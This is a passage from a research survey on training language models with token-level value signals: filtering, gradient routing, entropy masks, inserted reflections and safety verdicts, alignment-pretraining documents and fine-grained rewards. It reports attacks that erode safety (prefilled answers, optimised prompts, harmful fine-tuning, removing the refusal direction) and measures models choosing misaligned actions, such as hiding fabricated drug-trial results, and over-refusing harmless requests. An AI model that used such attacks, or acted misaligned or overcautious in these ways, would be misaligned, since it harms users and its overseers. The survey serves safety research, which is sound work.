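The mechanism is much less promising for values. A developer can make "thrombus" unfamiliar, but cruelty mostly uses familiar words. The model will have seen "you" and "idiot" in harmless sentences, as Rathi and Radford note about toxic tokens in general, so it can't identify a cruel use from the words alone. A refusal based on unfamiliarity also wouldn't be a robust value, because it would treat an insult and a rare dialect alike and would disappear once further training made the insult familiar. The model needs to distinguish between uses of the same words, and the filtered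 models did poorly at a similar distinction.

### Toxic text as a lesson in toxicity

Experiments with toxic data support the same conclusion. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. Models trained on more 4chan text became better at detecting toxicity. Linear classifiers on their attention heads (the components that gather information from earlier tokens) separated toxic from harmless text more accurately, by about one percentage point on average. More heads also reached very high accuracy, which matters more for controlling the model later. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity.

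They then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups.

| Pretraining text | No treatment | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
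| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. On a different set of prompts, the strongly steered clean model had a lower toxicity score (13.3, against 20.1 for the weakly steered 4chan model), but it again predicted ordinary text less well. The toxic text hardly improved the results of supervised fine-tuning. Above 10% toxic text, the advantage under steering began to shrink.

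Li and colleagues also attacked both models with automatically optimised prompts. Without steering, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with toxic text. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The toxic text made the model safer only when combined with steering, because it gave the steering a clearer target.

These results are consistent with the medical ones, because keeping knowledge out of a model is a different aim from teaching it to recognise and avoid a kind of behaviour. Loss masking might serve the second aim, since the model processes the toxic passage as context but is not trained to produce it. However, Li and colleagues did not test masking, and it did not improve refusals in the medical experiment.

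### Sending updates to parameters that can be deleted

Another approach lets the model learn from every token but controls which parts of the model are updated. *Gradient Routing* (2024) reports an experiment with a 0.7-billion-parameter model and a list of 20 tokens from virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". The training code directed the updates from these tokens to a small set of units in the first eight layers, so that a developer could later delete those units. After deletion, and even after some retraining on virology, the loss was 0.182 higher than before on texts about hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on general web text. The damage extended well beyond the 20 labelled tokens, which suggests that related knowledge had collected in the same units.

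In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this into a method called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only these reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles could update the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

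The labels in this experiment covered whole articles, so biology inside an article on medicine or chemistry went unlabelled. Filtering can't remove this unlabelled biology, but routing can partly contain it, because once the reserved parameters are good at biology, unlabelled biology mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of deleting its Spanish. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million Spanish tokens. This leakage, as a share of the unlabelled tokens, fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

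On Wikipedia, routing removed more biology than either of two document filters for the same loss of general knowledge, but used about 5% more computing. It resisted fine-tuning no better than strict filtering did. Both models needed 92 million biology tokens to recover, compared with 13 million after RMU. Shilov and colleagues worked with very small models and measured only prediction loss, so it's unclear how well the method would remove a skill from a large model.

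Routing lets the developer delete the reserved parameters before release, or keep a complete version for trusted users, whereas conditional training leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model, tied to a label. Deleting the parameters might also remove the model's ability to recognise the unwanted material, but the experiments did not test this.

### Training on the uncertain tokens

In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, and a developer can use its own uncertainty to choose tokens. The usual measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution:

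H = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy on over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.67. The uncertain positions often held words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction, while the certain ones mostly completed a word or a formula.

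They then trained with DAPO on only the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. The reward was still based on the final answer, but it was applied only to those tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 70.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points and an 8-billion-parameter model only 0.5. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% of tokens instead caused a large drop in its score. The models trained on high-entropy tokens also wrote longer answers, by about a quarter for the largest, which may account for some of the gain.

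Dropping 80% of the tokens changes an update by much less than 80% if the dropped tokens are ones the model is already confident about, because those contribute little to an ordinary update. Consistent with this, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in a model trained by reinforcement learning, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the change in the model's predictions, measured on a small sample of 2,048 tokens of mathematics.

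Later replications of the mask gave mixed results. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on only high-entropy tokens. The model averaged 34.35% on four benchmarks, compared with 34.39% when trained on all tokens. On the hardest benchmark, problems from the AIME competition, it scored 1.8%, down from 5.8% with all tokens. Training on a random 20% of tokens gave an average of 33.7%. Because a random sample did nearly as well as the full set, matching the full set's average with the high-entropy 20% is weak evidence that those tokens are especially useful for training.

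Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, traced part of the disagreement to a detail of the ranking. They trained the same base model in several ways:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, DAPO | 83.0% | 24.4% | 17.7% |
| Top 20%, with Wang and colleagues' released script | 82.7% | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| Top 20% of the batch, DAPO settings | 74.1% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
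| Top 20% of each response, DAPO settings | 82.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |

With one cut-off for the whole batch, a long, hesitant, wrong answer keeps most of its tokens, while a short, confident, correct one can lose all of them. The mask then also changes how much each answer counts in training. Ranking tokens within each response avoids this. The table's comparisons are uncertain, however, because each row is a single run. When Zhao and colleagues repeated plain DAPO with three different orders of the training problems, its MATH500 score had a standard deviation of 10.7 points, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest MATH500 scores in the table.

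They also worked out what an ideal selection would measure. At any position, let Q(a) be the probability of a correct final answer if the model continues with token a. The position matters to the extent that Q varies between the tokens the model might choose, so they define its forking value as the variance of Q under the model's own probabilities. Added up along a response, the expected forking values equal V(1 − V), the variance of the final right-or-wrong score, where V is the chance of success at the start. The forking value also splits into two factors:

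variance of Q = C × κ, with C = 1 − Σₐ π(a)²

C is the probability that two independent draws would give different tokens, and κ is half the average squared difference in Q when they do. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "add" or "multiply", and these lead to success with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. C is 0.5, κ is 0.32 and the forking value is 0.16. If the model is instead equally likely to write "nine" or "9", and both lead to success equally often, C and the uncertainty are unchanged but the forking value is 0. A position with low uncertainty cannot matter much, but one with high uncertainty may not matter either.

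Measuring κ requires many continuations from each position. Zhao and colleagues did this for a sample and found that the most uncertain 20% of tokens accounted for 68% of the forking value in correct answers and 63% in wrong ones. They let a token's weight decline smoothly with its rank within the response instead of using a hard cut-off. Together with measures to stabilise training, this raised the average over three runs from 78.3% to 86.0% on MATH500 and from 22.1% to 32.6% on AIME 2024. The responses were longer, so training processed about twice as many tokens, but the method also scored higher at equal numbers of tokens.

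Entropy can mislead even as a measure of how close the choice between tokens is. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that entropy also rises when one token is the clear favourite and many unlikely tokens share the remaining probability. If the favourite has a probability of 0.6 and 400 other tokens have 0.001 each, the entropy is about 3.1 nats, over four times that of an even choice between two tokens. The paper therefore uses the gap between the two most probable tokens instead.

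With images, selecting tokens by entropy can lead to the opposite error, missing tokens that matter. In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the benefit of high-entropy tokens on written mathematics. On visual problems, however, training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave an average of 56.5%, against 57.1% for all tokens. A word that describes a picture can be decisive for the answer and still have low entropy, because the picture leaves little doubt about it. At 20%, selection by entropy missed 41% of the tokens that depended most on the image. When they combined entropy with a measure of this dependence, the average rose to 58.8%.

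An entropy mask would miss a bad habit in the same way. If a model almost always follows "nine, you" with "idiot", the entropy at that point is close to 0, so the mask discards the penalty on "idiot". Training could still discourage the earlier "you" if the model was uncertain there. The experiments with entropy masks tested whether models answer mathematical and similar problems correctly, so they offer no direct evidence about manners or honesty.

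### Selecting tokens in preference pairs

Selective preference optimisation applies the idea to pairs of replies. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) first trains an auxiliary model with DPO on a moderate number of pairs, then scores each token in a larger dataset by that model's log ratio, β log(π/ρ). The main model is trained on only the highest-scoring tokens of each preferred reply and the lowest-scoring tokens of each rejected one.

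Suppose people prefer "Nine, obviously" to "No idea". Ordinary DPO raises the probability of "obviously" along with "Nine". If the auxiliary model has learned from other pairs that people dislike a condescending tone, it can give "obviously" a low score and exclude it from training. This selection depends on the word in the reply, whereas an entropy mask gives every candidate at a position the same weight. A wrong score can therefore change what the main model learns to prefer, as well as how fast it learns. The method relies on the theory that DPO recovers token values at the optimum, but a model trained on a moderate number of pairs may be far from that optimum.

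Later variants try to avoid the extra computation the auxiliary model requires. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) scores tokens by the difference in log-probability between the current policy and a reference model, and uses stronger reference models to improve the scores. *ConfPO* (2025) selects tokens by the policy's own confidence, so selection requires no second model, extra passes through the network or annotations from a system such as GPT-4. However, confidence doesn't measure whether a token is good, so the value signal still comes entirely from people's choice between the two replies.

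## Do comments written into the training text teach values better than scores?

A weight, a mask or a control token can mark "You idiot, ask a clerk" as undesirable, but none of them can give a reason. A comment can. Suppose a developer inserts a sentence straight after the insult: "I wouldn't call a lost passenger an idiot, because the question is reasonable and the insult humiliates someone who needs help." The model learns this sentence like any other text. If x is the document and r is a comment inserted after its first k tokens, training maximises

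log π(x) + log π(r | x₁, …, x_k, marker)

where the marker is a special token that announces a change of speaker.

A comment holds more information than a score, but it acts on the model less directly. Conditional training puts the label before the text it describes, whereas a comment follows the text, so the model learns what to say about it. An insult in the text keeps its weight of 1, so the model still learns to write it. The method can only work if the model later answers users in the voice it learned from the comments.

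### Reflections from the start of pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give the assistant a single persona with known values. By "persona" they mean the traits, values and style that stay constant across everything one speaker writes. A common hypothesis is that a model learns to imitate many personas during pretraining, and later training assembles the assistant from pieces of them.

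They defined those values in a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and wellbeing. A language model read the constitution and the first part of a web document, then wrote a short first-person reflection, citing any relevant articles by number. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and were inserted at random points in the documents. About 10% of the documents received one, and they made up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

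Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had rated harmful, and half was a random sample of benign text. A stronger model checked 975 documents from the classifier's most severe class, confirmed 2.7% as severe, and judged 61% benign. The persona therefore commented on a good deal of benign text even in the "harmful" half.

The training code hid each reflection from the rest of the document, so the model learned to predict the text after it as if the reflection were not there. This prevented the reflection from acting as a control token for that text.

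Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and five of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion. At each size, one version had reflections throughout pretraining, one had them only in midtraining, and one had them in both. The other two had none, and for one of these, the researchers masked the loss on harmful documents. They then fine-tuned all five versions on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the persona's voice.

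The researchers tested the models in three ways. The first, a constitution test, described 678 situations with four possible actions each, only one of which complied with the constitution. The second posed moral dilemmas that the training did not target, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The third used eight collections of harmful requests, many of them disguised or optimised to get past a model's refusals. The table shows by how many percentage points the model with reflections throughout outperformed the one with reflections only in midtraining.

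| Test | 1.7B model, 100B tokens | 3B model, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky choice in dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Constitution test, hard items | about 7 | 14 |
| Resisting harmful requests | none | none |

On the dilemmas, the larger model with early reflections also beat the model without reflections by 18 points, so adding them late had not helped. The early models ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. Every model with reflections resisted harmful requests better than the two without, and adding reflections only in midtraining worked as well as adding them early, or slightly better.

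These scores are based on probabilities because the models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. When asked to answer the constitution test with a letter, they picked the first option about 95% of the time, whatever it was. The researchers therefore presented each item in four orders and added up the log-probabilities of the letters for each action. This removes the effect of position and reveals a preference, but a model that slightly prefers honesty when comparing options might still lie in a conversation.

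The tests also have weaknesses. An audit found that only 42.8% of the dilemmas' labels for risky actions were clearly correct. Minder and colleagues used only the dilemmas with correct labels, though the models ranked the same when all the dilemmas were included. On a sample of the constitution test, a 35-billion-parameter assistant that had never seen the constitution scored 94.2%, while the best 3-billion-parameter models scored about 67% on the full test. Much of what this test measures is therefore moral judgement that larger assistants already have, so a large model would have less to gain.

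### Binding the persona to the assistant

When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same prompts with ordinary answers, the early model lost its special advantage on the dilemmas. They conclude that the reflections help with the dilemmas only if fine-tuning connects the assistant to the persona from pretraining, which they call persona binding. The wording and content of the answers mattered far more than opening the assistant's turn with the marker from pretraining. Results on the constitution test and resistance to harmful requests depended much less on persona binding.

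One experiment tested whether values could pass from pretraining to the assistant without any examples in fine-tuning. For each of five articles of the constitution in turn, every conversation that cited the article was removed from the fine-tuning data. The early model still cited the missing article in four of the five cases, and on average 21% as often as after full fine-tuning. The model without reflections never did, since it had never come across the articles' numbers. Something had carried over from pretraining, though citing an article is easier than following it.

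Other research suggests why an early start might matter. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they found usable directions after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding one of these early directions to the finished assistant's internal activity still made it express the trait. Post-training evidently kept the representation and changed how readily the model used it. But the directions kept shifting during pretraining, and humour had barely emerged by the end. The persistence of the early directions also doesn't show that a given reflection influences the model more early in training than late.

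Minder and colleagues tested how durable the binding was by removing the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that drives its refusals. All the models then became vulnerable to harmful requests, and those trained on reflections lost the most resistance. On the dilemmas and the constitution test, the early models did worse than before but kept their lead. The researchers infer that values lie deeper than refusals, but the evidence is limited because the procedure targets refusals, and a model can choose between two actions without refusing.

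Further training is a more neutral test. After 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, all the models did worse on values, though those with early reflections still did better than the others. Plainly worded harmful requests had succeeded about 2% of the time before this training, and afterwards succeeded 20 to 60% of the time, depending on the model. Early reflections gave no clear protection against this. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data restored the values and the refusals in every model.

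### What the reflections need to contain

Minder and colleagues tried third-person reflections and plain summaries with the smaller model. Both left it close to the untreated model on the constitution test, with slightly better resistance to harmful requests. The summaries' failure is easy to understand because they contain no judgement. The failure of the third-person reflections is more surprising because they can express the same judgement as the original version in nearly the same words.

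If the model only learned moral facts from the comments, it should matter little whether they were written in the first or third person. The result fits the idea that the model has to learn the judgements as those of the speaker it writes as. A less interesting possible explanation is that the fine-tuning answers were in the first person, so third-person comments matched them less well.

Reflections on only harmful or only benign documents also gave weaker results on the constitution test and against harmful requests. Reflections that gave reasons for refusing improved the model's choices in dilemmas but led to worse results on the other two tests. None of these variants made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. It refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of them.

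The ablations were all run at the smaller scale, where the five main versions behaved similarly on the dilemmas. These results therefore can't show which ingredient produced the 19-point lead at the larger scale.

The early and late versions differed in more than timing, which also complicates the comparison between them. In the late version, midtraining repeated the annotated documents with the loss on the reflections alone, so the model didn't learn to predict a document and the comment on it together. Learning them together seems to matter. When the researchers tried a variant that masked the loss on harmful documents but kept it on the reflections, the constitution score again fell close to that of the untreated model. The cases aren't identical, though, because the late version's model had learned the documents earlier in training.

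Both versions used the same amount of reflection text, which is a strength of the design. But the late version was trained on all of it in the final stage, as the learning rate fell to zero. That stage also had nearly three times as many steps as the one it replaced, because the annotated documents were not packed together. The early version's advantage may come from timing, from spreading the reflections out, or from learning them alongside the documents.

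The method is also expensive at this scale. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining one 3-billion-parameter model.

### A verdict after every segment

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used much shorter comments and placed them much more densely. They split all their pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words. After each segment, they inserted a verdict from a small safety classifier, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. They added an end-of-text token after every "Unsafe" verdict to teach the model to stop there. Fine-tuning used the same format and added a verdict on the user's request at the start of the answer.

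Such a verdict carries about as much information as the control tokens of Korbak and colleagues, but it comes after the segment it judges, so the model makes a judgement where an operator would have set a label. SafeLM's tag also marked unsafe text, but it was placed at random, so it could appear before the harmful words. Because a verdict comes only at the end of each segment, a model that misjudges the request can write a whole segment before the next verdict stops it.

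To show why such monitoring might be necessary, Li and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Naming a drug in answer to a request for a way to cause heart failure counted as harmful, but warning that a drug causes heart failure did not. They removed all the harmful statements from the training data of a 135-million-parameter model, but it could still infer harmful answers from the warnings. An attack that supplied the first words of the answer succeeded in 30.6% of cases, and after harmless fine-tuning 43.2% of harmful requests succeeded. Adding verdicts to the same data reduced these figures to 7.6% and 2.2%. Removing the warnings as well as the harmful statements brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%, compared with 75% for the model trained with verdicts.

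A 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens of real text with verdicts included recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model trained on verdicts only in fine-tuning, but it raised slightly more false alarms. Models pretrained with verdicts also withstood attacks better at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The gap in recognising unsafe text narrowed as the models grew, because larger models learned more from the verdicts in fine-tuning.

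This comparison changes both the number of verdicts and when the model sees them. A verdict every hundred words or so adds up to hundreds of millions over pretraining, far more than fine-tuning can supply. The model may judge better simply because it trained on more verdicts.

Its resistance to harmful fine-tuning also depended on two measures by the developer. Li and colleagues mixed a few of the original examples into the attacker's data and opened each answer with the token that begins a verdict. With both measures, only 7% of harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning on harmful answers, compared with more than 75% for a standard model and for SafeLM. Without them, fine-tuning easily erased the habit of judging, and the model refused less often as a result. Harmful requests then succeeded 79.5% of the time after harmful fine-tuning, and even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate from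 0 to 20.75%.

### When to start

Korbak and colleagues had found labels more effective when used from the start of pretraining than when added near the end, but the models given labels from the start also saw more labelled text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied the starting point directly. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, and introduced SafeLM's rewritten web text, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Until they did, a model saw only text rated safe.

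With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at about 20% was best. When the models used SafeLM's search, starting from the beginning was best, although models with a delayed start resisted automatically optimised attacks better. The search depends on how well the model has learned to predict the warning tag.

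Starting early also made safe and harmful text easier to separate in the model's internal activity, especially when the data included tags. But the models with the clearest separation were not the safest under ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the models that started earlier also saw more of the safety data. They argue that timing must matter in its own right, because more safety data did not always make a model safer. This doesn't follow, because a moderate amount of safety data could work better than a large amount, which would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect. To separate timing from amount, the researchers would have to give models the same amount of safety data at different times, as Minder and colleagues tried to do.

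### Documents about how an AI behaves

Developers can also describe good behaviour in standalone documents, rather than in comments on web pages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1% of the data consisted of invented news stories, research papers, film plots and other documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI chose the responsible action in one set of documents and the harmful action in the other. The table shows how often the models, before any post-training, preferred the misaligned action when given two options.

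| Pretraining data | Questions that the documents were based on | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of documents were similar in subject, form and quantity, so the difference between the last two rows comes from how the AI behaves in the documents. Few experiments on value signals isolate content this well. The improvement on the other questions also shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. The effect persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

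Unlike Minder and colleagues, Tice and colleagues found little need for an early start. After post-training, models trained on the aligned documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. Models trained on a tenth as many, in an extra stage at the end, chose it 15.2% of the time, so the late documents were much more efficient. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different signals and asked different questions, but they do rule out a general law that values must be taught from the first token.

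Choosing between two described actions is an easy test for a model that has read thousands of stories about such choices. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post, describes a harder test. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of either aligned or misaligned documents from Tice and colleagues. They then trained the copies to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

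On the two-choice questions, the models still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In realistic conversations, the two sets of documents had similar effects on most tests, and both left the model at least as well aligned as a model with neither. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the model trained on misaligned documents did best. On tests where the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by drawing the model's attention to alignment as a topic, however the AI in them behaved. If so, the content of the stories matters much less than the two-choice scores imply.

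Model spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, trains a model on documents about the principles behind its intended behaviour before fine-tuning it on examples of that behaviour. The documents are meant to help the model draw the right lesson from examples that several motives could explain. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) confirmed that documents of this general kind can have this effect, then examined how easily the effect breaks down.

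In their main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which divides work fairly among qualified crews, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the charter's choice. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

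In conversation, the second model still explained and endorsed the charter about as much as the first. A model can therefore talk about a principle that no longer guides its choices, which is a reason for caution about the 21% of citations that survived in Minder and colleagues' experiment. Their chemistry material also did not contradict the constitution, so they did not test whether the early models' lead would survive conflicting examples like those that overrode the charter.

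Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the model had read about but not seen demonstrated in fine-tuning. The model followed two such clauses of the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. Both improvements were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a dispatcher apply them. Most of these results come from single training runs in an invented setting, but they agree with Minder and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning has to match what the model learned before.

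### Does a comment have to stand next to the text it judges?

Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices by training on documents that didn't comment on other text. A value signal therefore doesn't have to be attached to specific passages to affect answers to two-choice questions. Comments within a text might still teach something that separate documents can't, such as how to notice an insult in the middle of a timetable.

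Minder and colleagues tested this directly in one ablation by moving the reflections from random points inside the documents to the end, still with one reflection per document. The score on the constitution test clearly fell and resistance to harmful requests was marginally worse, but choices in dilemmas improved slightly. They ran the test only on the smaller model. Random placement also both varies the position of the reflections and puts them closer to the passages they discuss, so the test can't separate the effects of these two differences.

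There is less evidence on whether a written reason works better than a bare score in the same place. Minder and colleagues did not train a version with a simple label in place of each reflection, but they compared their small models with SafeLM, whose training included tags. SafeLM resisted harmful requests better, but it refused 33.2% of harmless ones and did worst on the constitution test. After fine-tuning in the persona's voice, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests but gave in to harmful ones more often. SafeLM had also trained on ten times as many tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether comments work better than labels.

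Li and colleagues came closer to changing only the comment by adding a short hint to their verdicts about how one segment led to the next. The longer comments made the model more resistant to hostile prompts, but fine-tuning without the developer's safeguards still broke it.

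## How are rewards for single tokens or phrases made in preference fine-tuning?

In preference fine-tuning, a reward model usually gives each reply a single score. Averaging over many replies eventually reveals which tokens mattered, and developers use rewards for phrases or single tokens to speed this up.

Some methods have people or detectors mark the faulty parts of a reply, which can add information missing from a single score for the whole reply. Other methods divide that score among the tokens. This can make learning faster or steadier, but it doesn't change the best policy if each reply's token rewards still add up to its original score.

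### Spans marked by people

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to highlight irrelevant or repetitive text and false or unverifiable statements in a model's answers to factual questions, and to note what each answer left out. Workers often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed fairly well about which sentences contained falsehoods. Wu, Hu and colleagues therefore trained one reward model to score the relevance of each part of a sentence, one to score the truth of each sentence, and one to score the completeness of the whole answer. During PPO, each reward is given at the last token of the text it scores.

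For the baseline, the same workers compared whole answers, which took them about as long as marking errors. Both rewards were used to train T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters. On 200 test questions, people found the answer from the model trained on marked errors more complete in 39 cases and less complete in 19. They preferred it overall in 61 cases and the baseline's answer in 49, a gap that chance could easily produce. The baseline's reward model predicted people's preferences with only 57% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, while the completeness model reached 71%. Asking people clearer questions may have helped as much as locating the errors.

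Their toxicity experiment better isolates the effect of where rewards are placed, because both versions used the same classifier, Perspective. One version scored the whole text once. The other scored the text after every sentence and rewarded each sentence by how much the toxicity score had fallen. These sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so both versions had the same goal. The researchers measured toxicity by taking the highest score among four continuations of each prompt and averaging over prompts. GPT-2 large started at 0.192 and reached 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept its text more fluent. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final scores, but the comparison is still good evidence that locating a fault can speed up learning.

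### Detected hallucinations

Marking errors by hand is slow, so recent work relies on automatic detectors, mostly for hallucinations (here, statements that the evidence doesn't support). *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a checker's verdict on each sentence to correct the sign of its tokens' advantage. If an answer has a positive advantage A but the evidence contradicts one of its sentences, the tokens in that sentence get −A. If an answer has a negative advantage but contains a supported sentence, that sentence's tokens get a positive weight of the same size, so a true sentence is no longer penalised for a wrong conclusion. But when all answers in a GRPO group score the same, A is 0, and changing its sign has no effect even if the checker has found false sentences.

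*BALTO* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) sets token weights without using the response's advantage. Suppose a timetable lists a train leaving at ten from platform four, and the model writes "The train leaves at nine from platform four". A language model extracts the claims, checks them and identifies the tokens that make each false claim false. "Nine" gets −1, the three tokens of the correct claim, "from platform four", get +1/3 each, and the remaining tokens get 0. In general, each false token gets −1 and each supported token gets N⁻/N⁺, where N⁻ and N⁺ are the numbers of false and supported tokens, so the weights in a response sum to zero. If a response has no errors, every weight is 0, which stops the model from being rewarded for adding safe facts.

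A pilot study shows why a single score per answer is inefficient for this task. When Qwen3-8B answered financial questions, only 2.77% of its tokens were hallucinated on average, yet 94.7% of groups of eight answers included at least one with a hallucination. Models trained with BALTO were the most faithful to their sources on all three benchmarks at both model sizes tested (4 and 8 billion parameters). They beat the strongest competing training method by 3.1 percentage points on average and by 6.7 at most. Some of the competing methods also used token rewards, so the average lead over response-level training was at least 3.1 points.

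Li and colleagues' explanation for this success is less convincing. They say that balanced weights move probability from false content to supported content, but each position in the text has its own probability distribution. A penalty on "nine" raises the probability of other likely hours at that position, which may favour "eight" over "ten", and the credit for "platform four" doesn't correct the hour. Their theorem guarantees lower gradient variance than GRPO if 4 times the average of (N⁻)² is less than the number of tokens. With errors in 2.77% of tokens, this condition fails for replies longer than about 325 tokens, though the variance may still be lower in practice.

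Token penalties also require a detector that can find the right words. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter detector that reached an F1 score of 78% at deciding whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 50% at locating the hallucinated text. It used the detected spans to compute one score for the whole response. This score is 1 if the detector finds nothing, and otherwise the negative of the share of the text it marked. A separate reward for good writing counts only when the detector finds nothing.

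In a single training run, this lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate on questions about several documents from 3.29% to 1.02%, as judged by the same detector. Yu and colleagues did not compare this score with token penalties based on the same spans, but those penalties would often have penalized harmless words because so many spans were in the wrong place.

Training can also reward a model for how it handles a span flagged as doubtful. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find doubtful claims in the output of Gemma-3-12B. The model then learned to maintain, retract or correct each claim, with rewards based on other probes. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself hallucinating less. Another 35 came from placing the corrections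 in the text, where they influenced what the model wrote next, and 13 came from the errors that the corrections resolved. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes whenever the model is in use.

### Dividing the score by attention

Most preference data contain no marked spans, but token rewards can also be derived from a reward model's attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each token when it computes the score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the score by each token's share of the attention to get that token's reward. If the reply "The train leaves at nine, you idiot" scores −1, and "idiot" receives half the attention and "nine" a tenth, their rewards are −0.5 and −0.1. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, all the rewards in a reply have the same sign, so a useful word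 in a bad reply can never receive a positive reward.

They argue that the method leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is true of the objective, since the shares add up to the score, but PPO computes each token's weight without the rewards that came before it. The reward for "nine" depends on the final score, and so on whether "idiot" follows. By completing the insult, "idiot" also makes the rewards of the earlier words negative, but only its own −0.5 counts towards its weight. Training can therefore be biased against finding the optimal policy.

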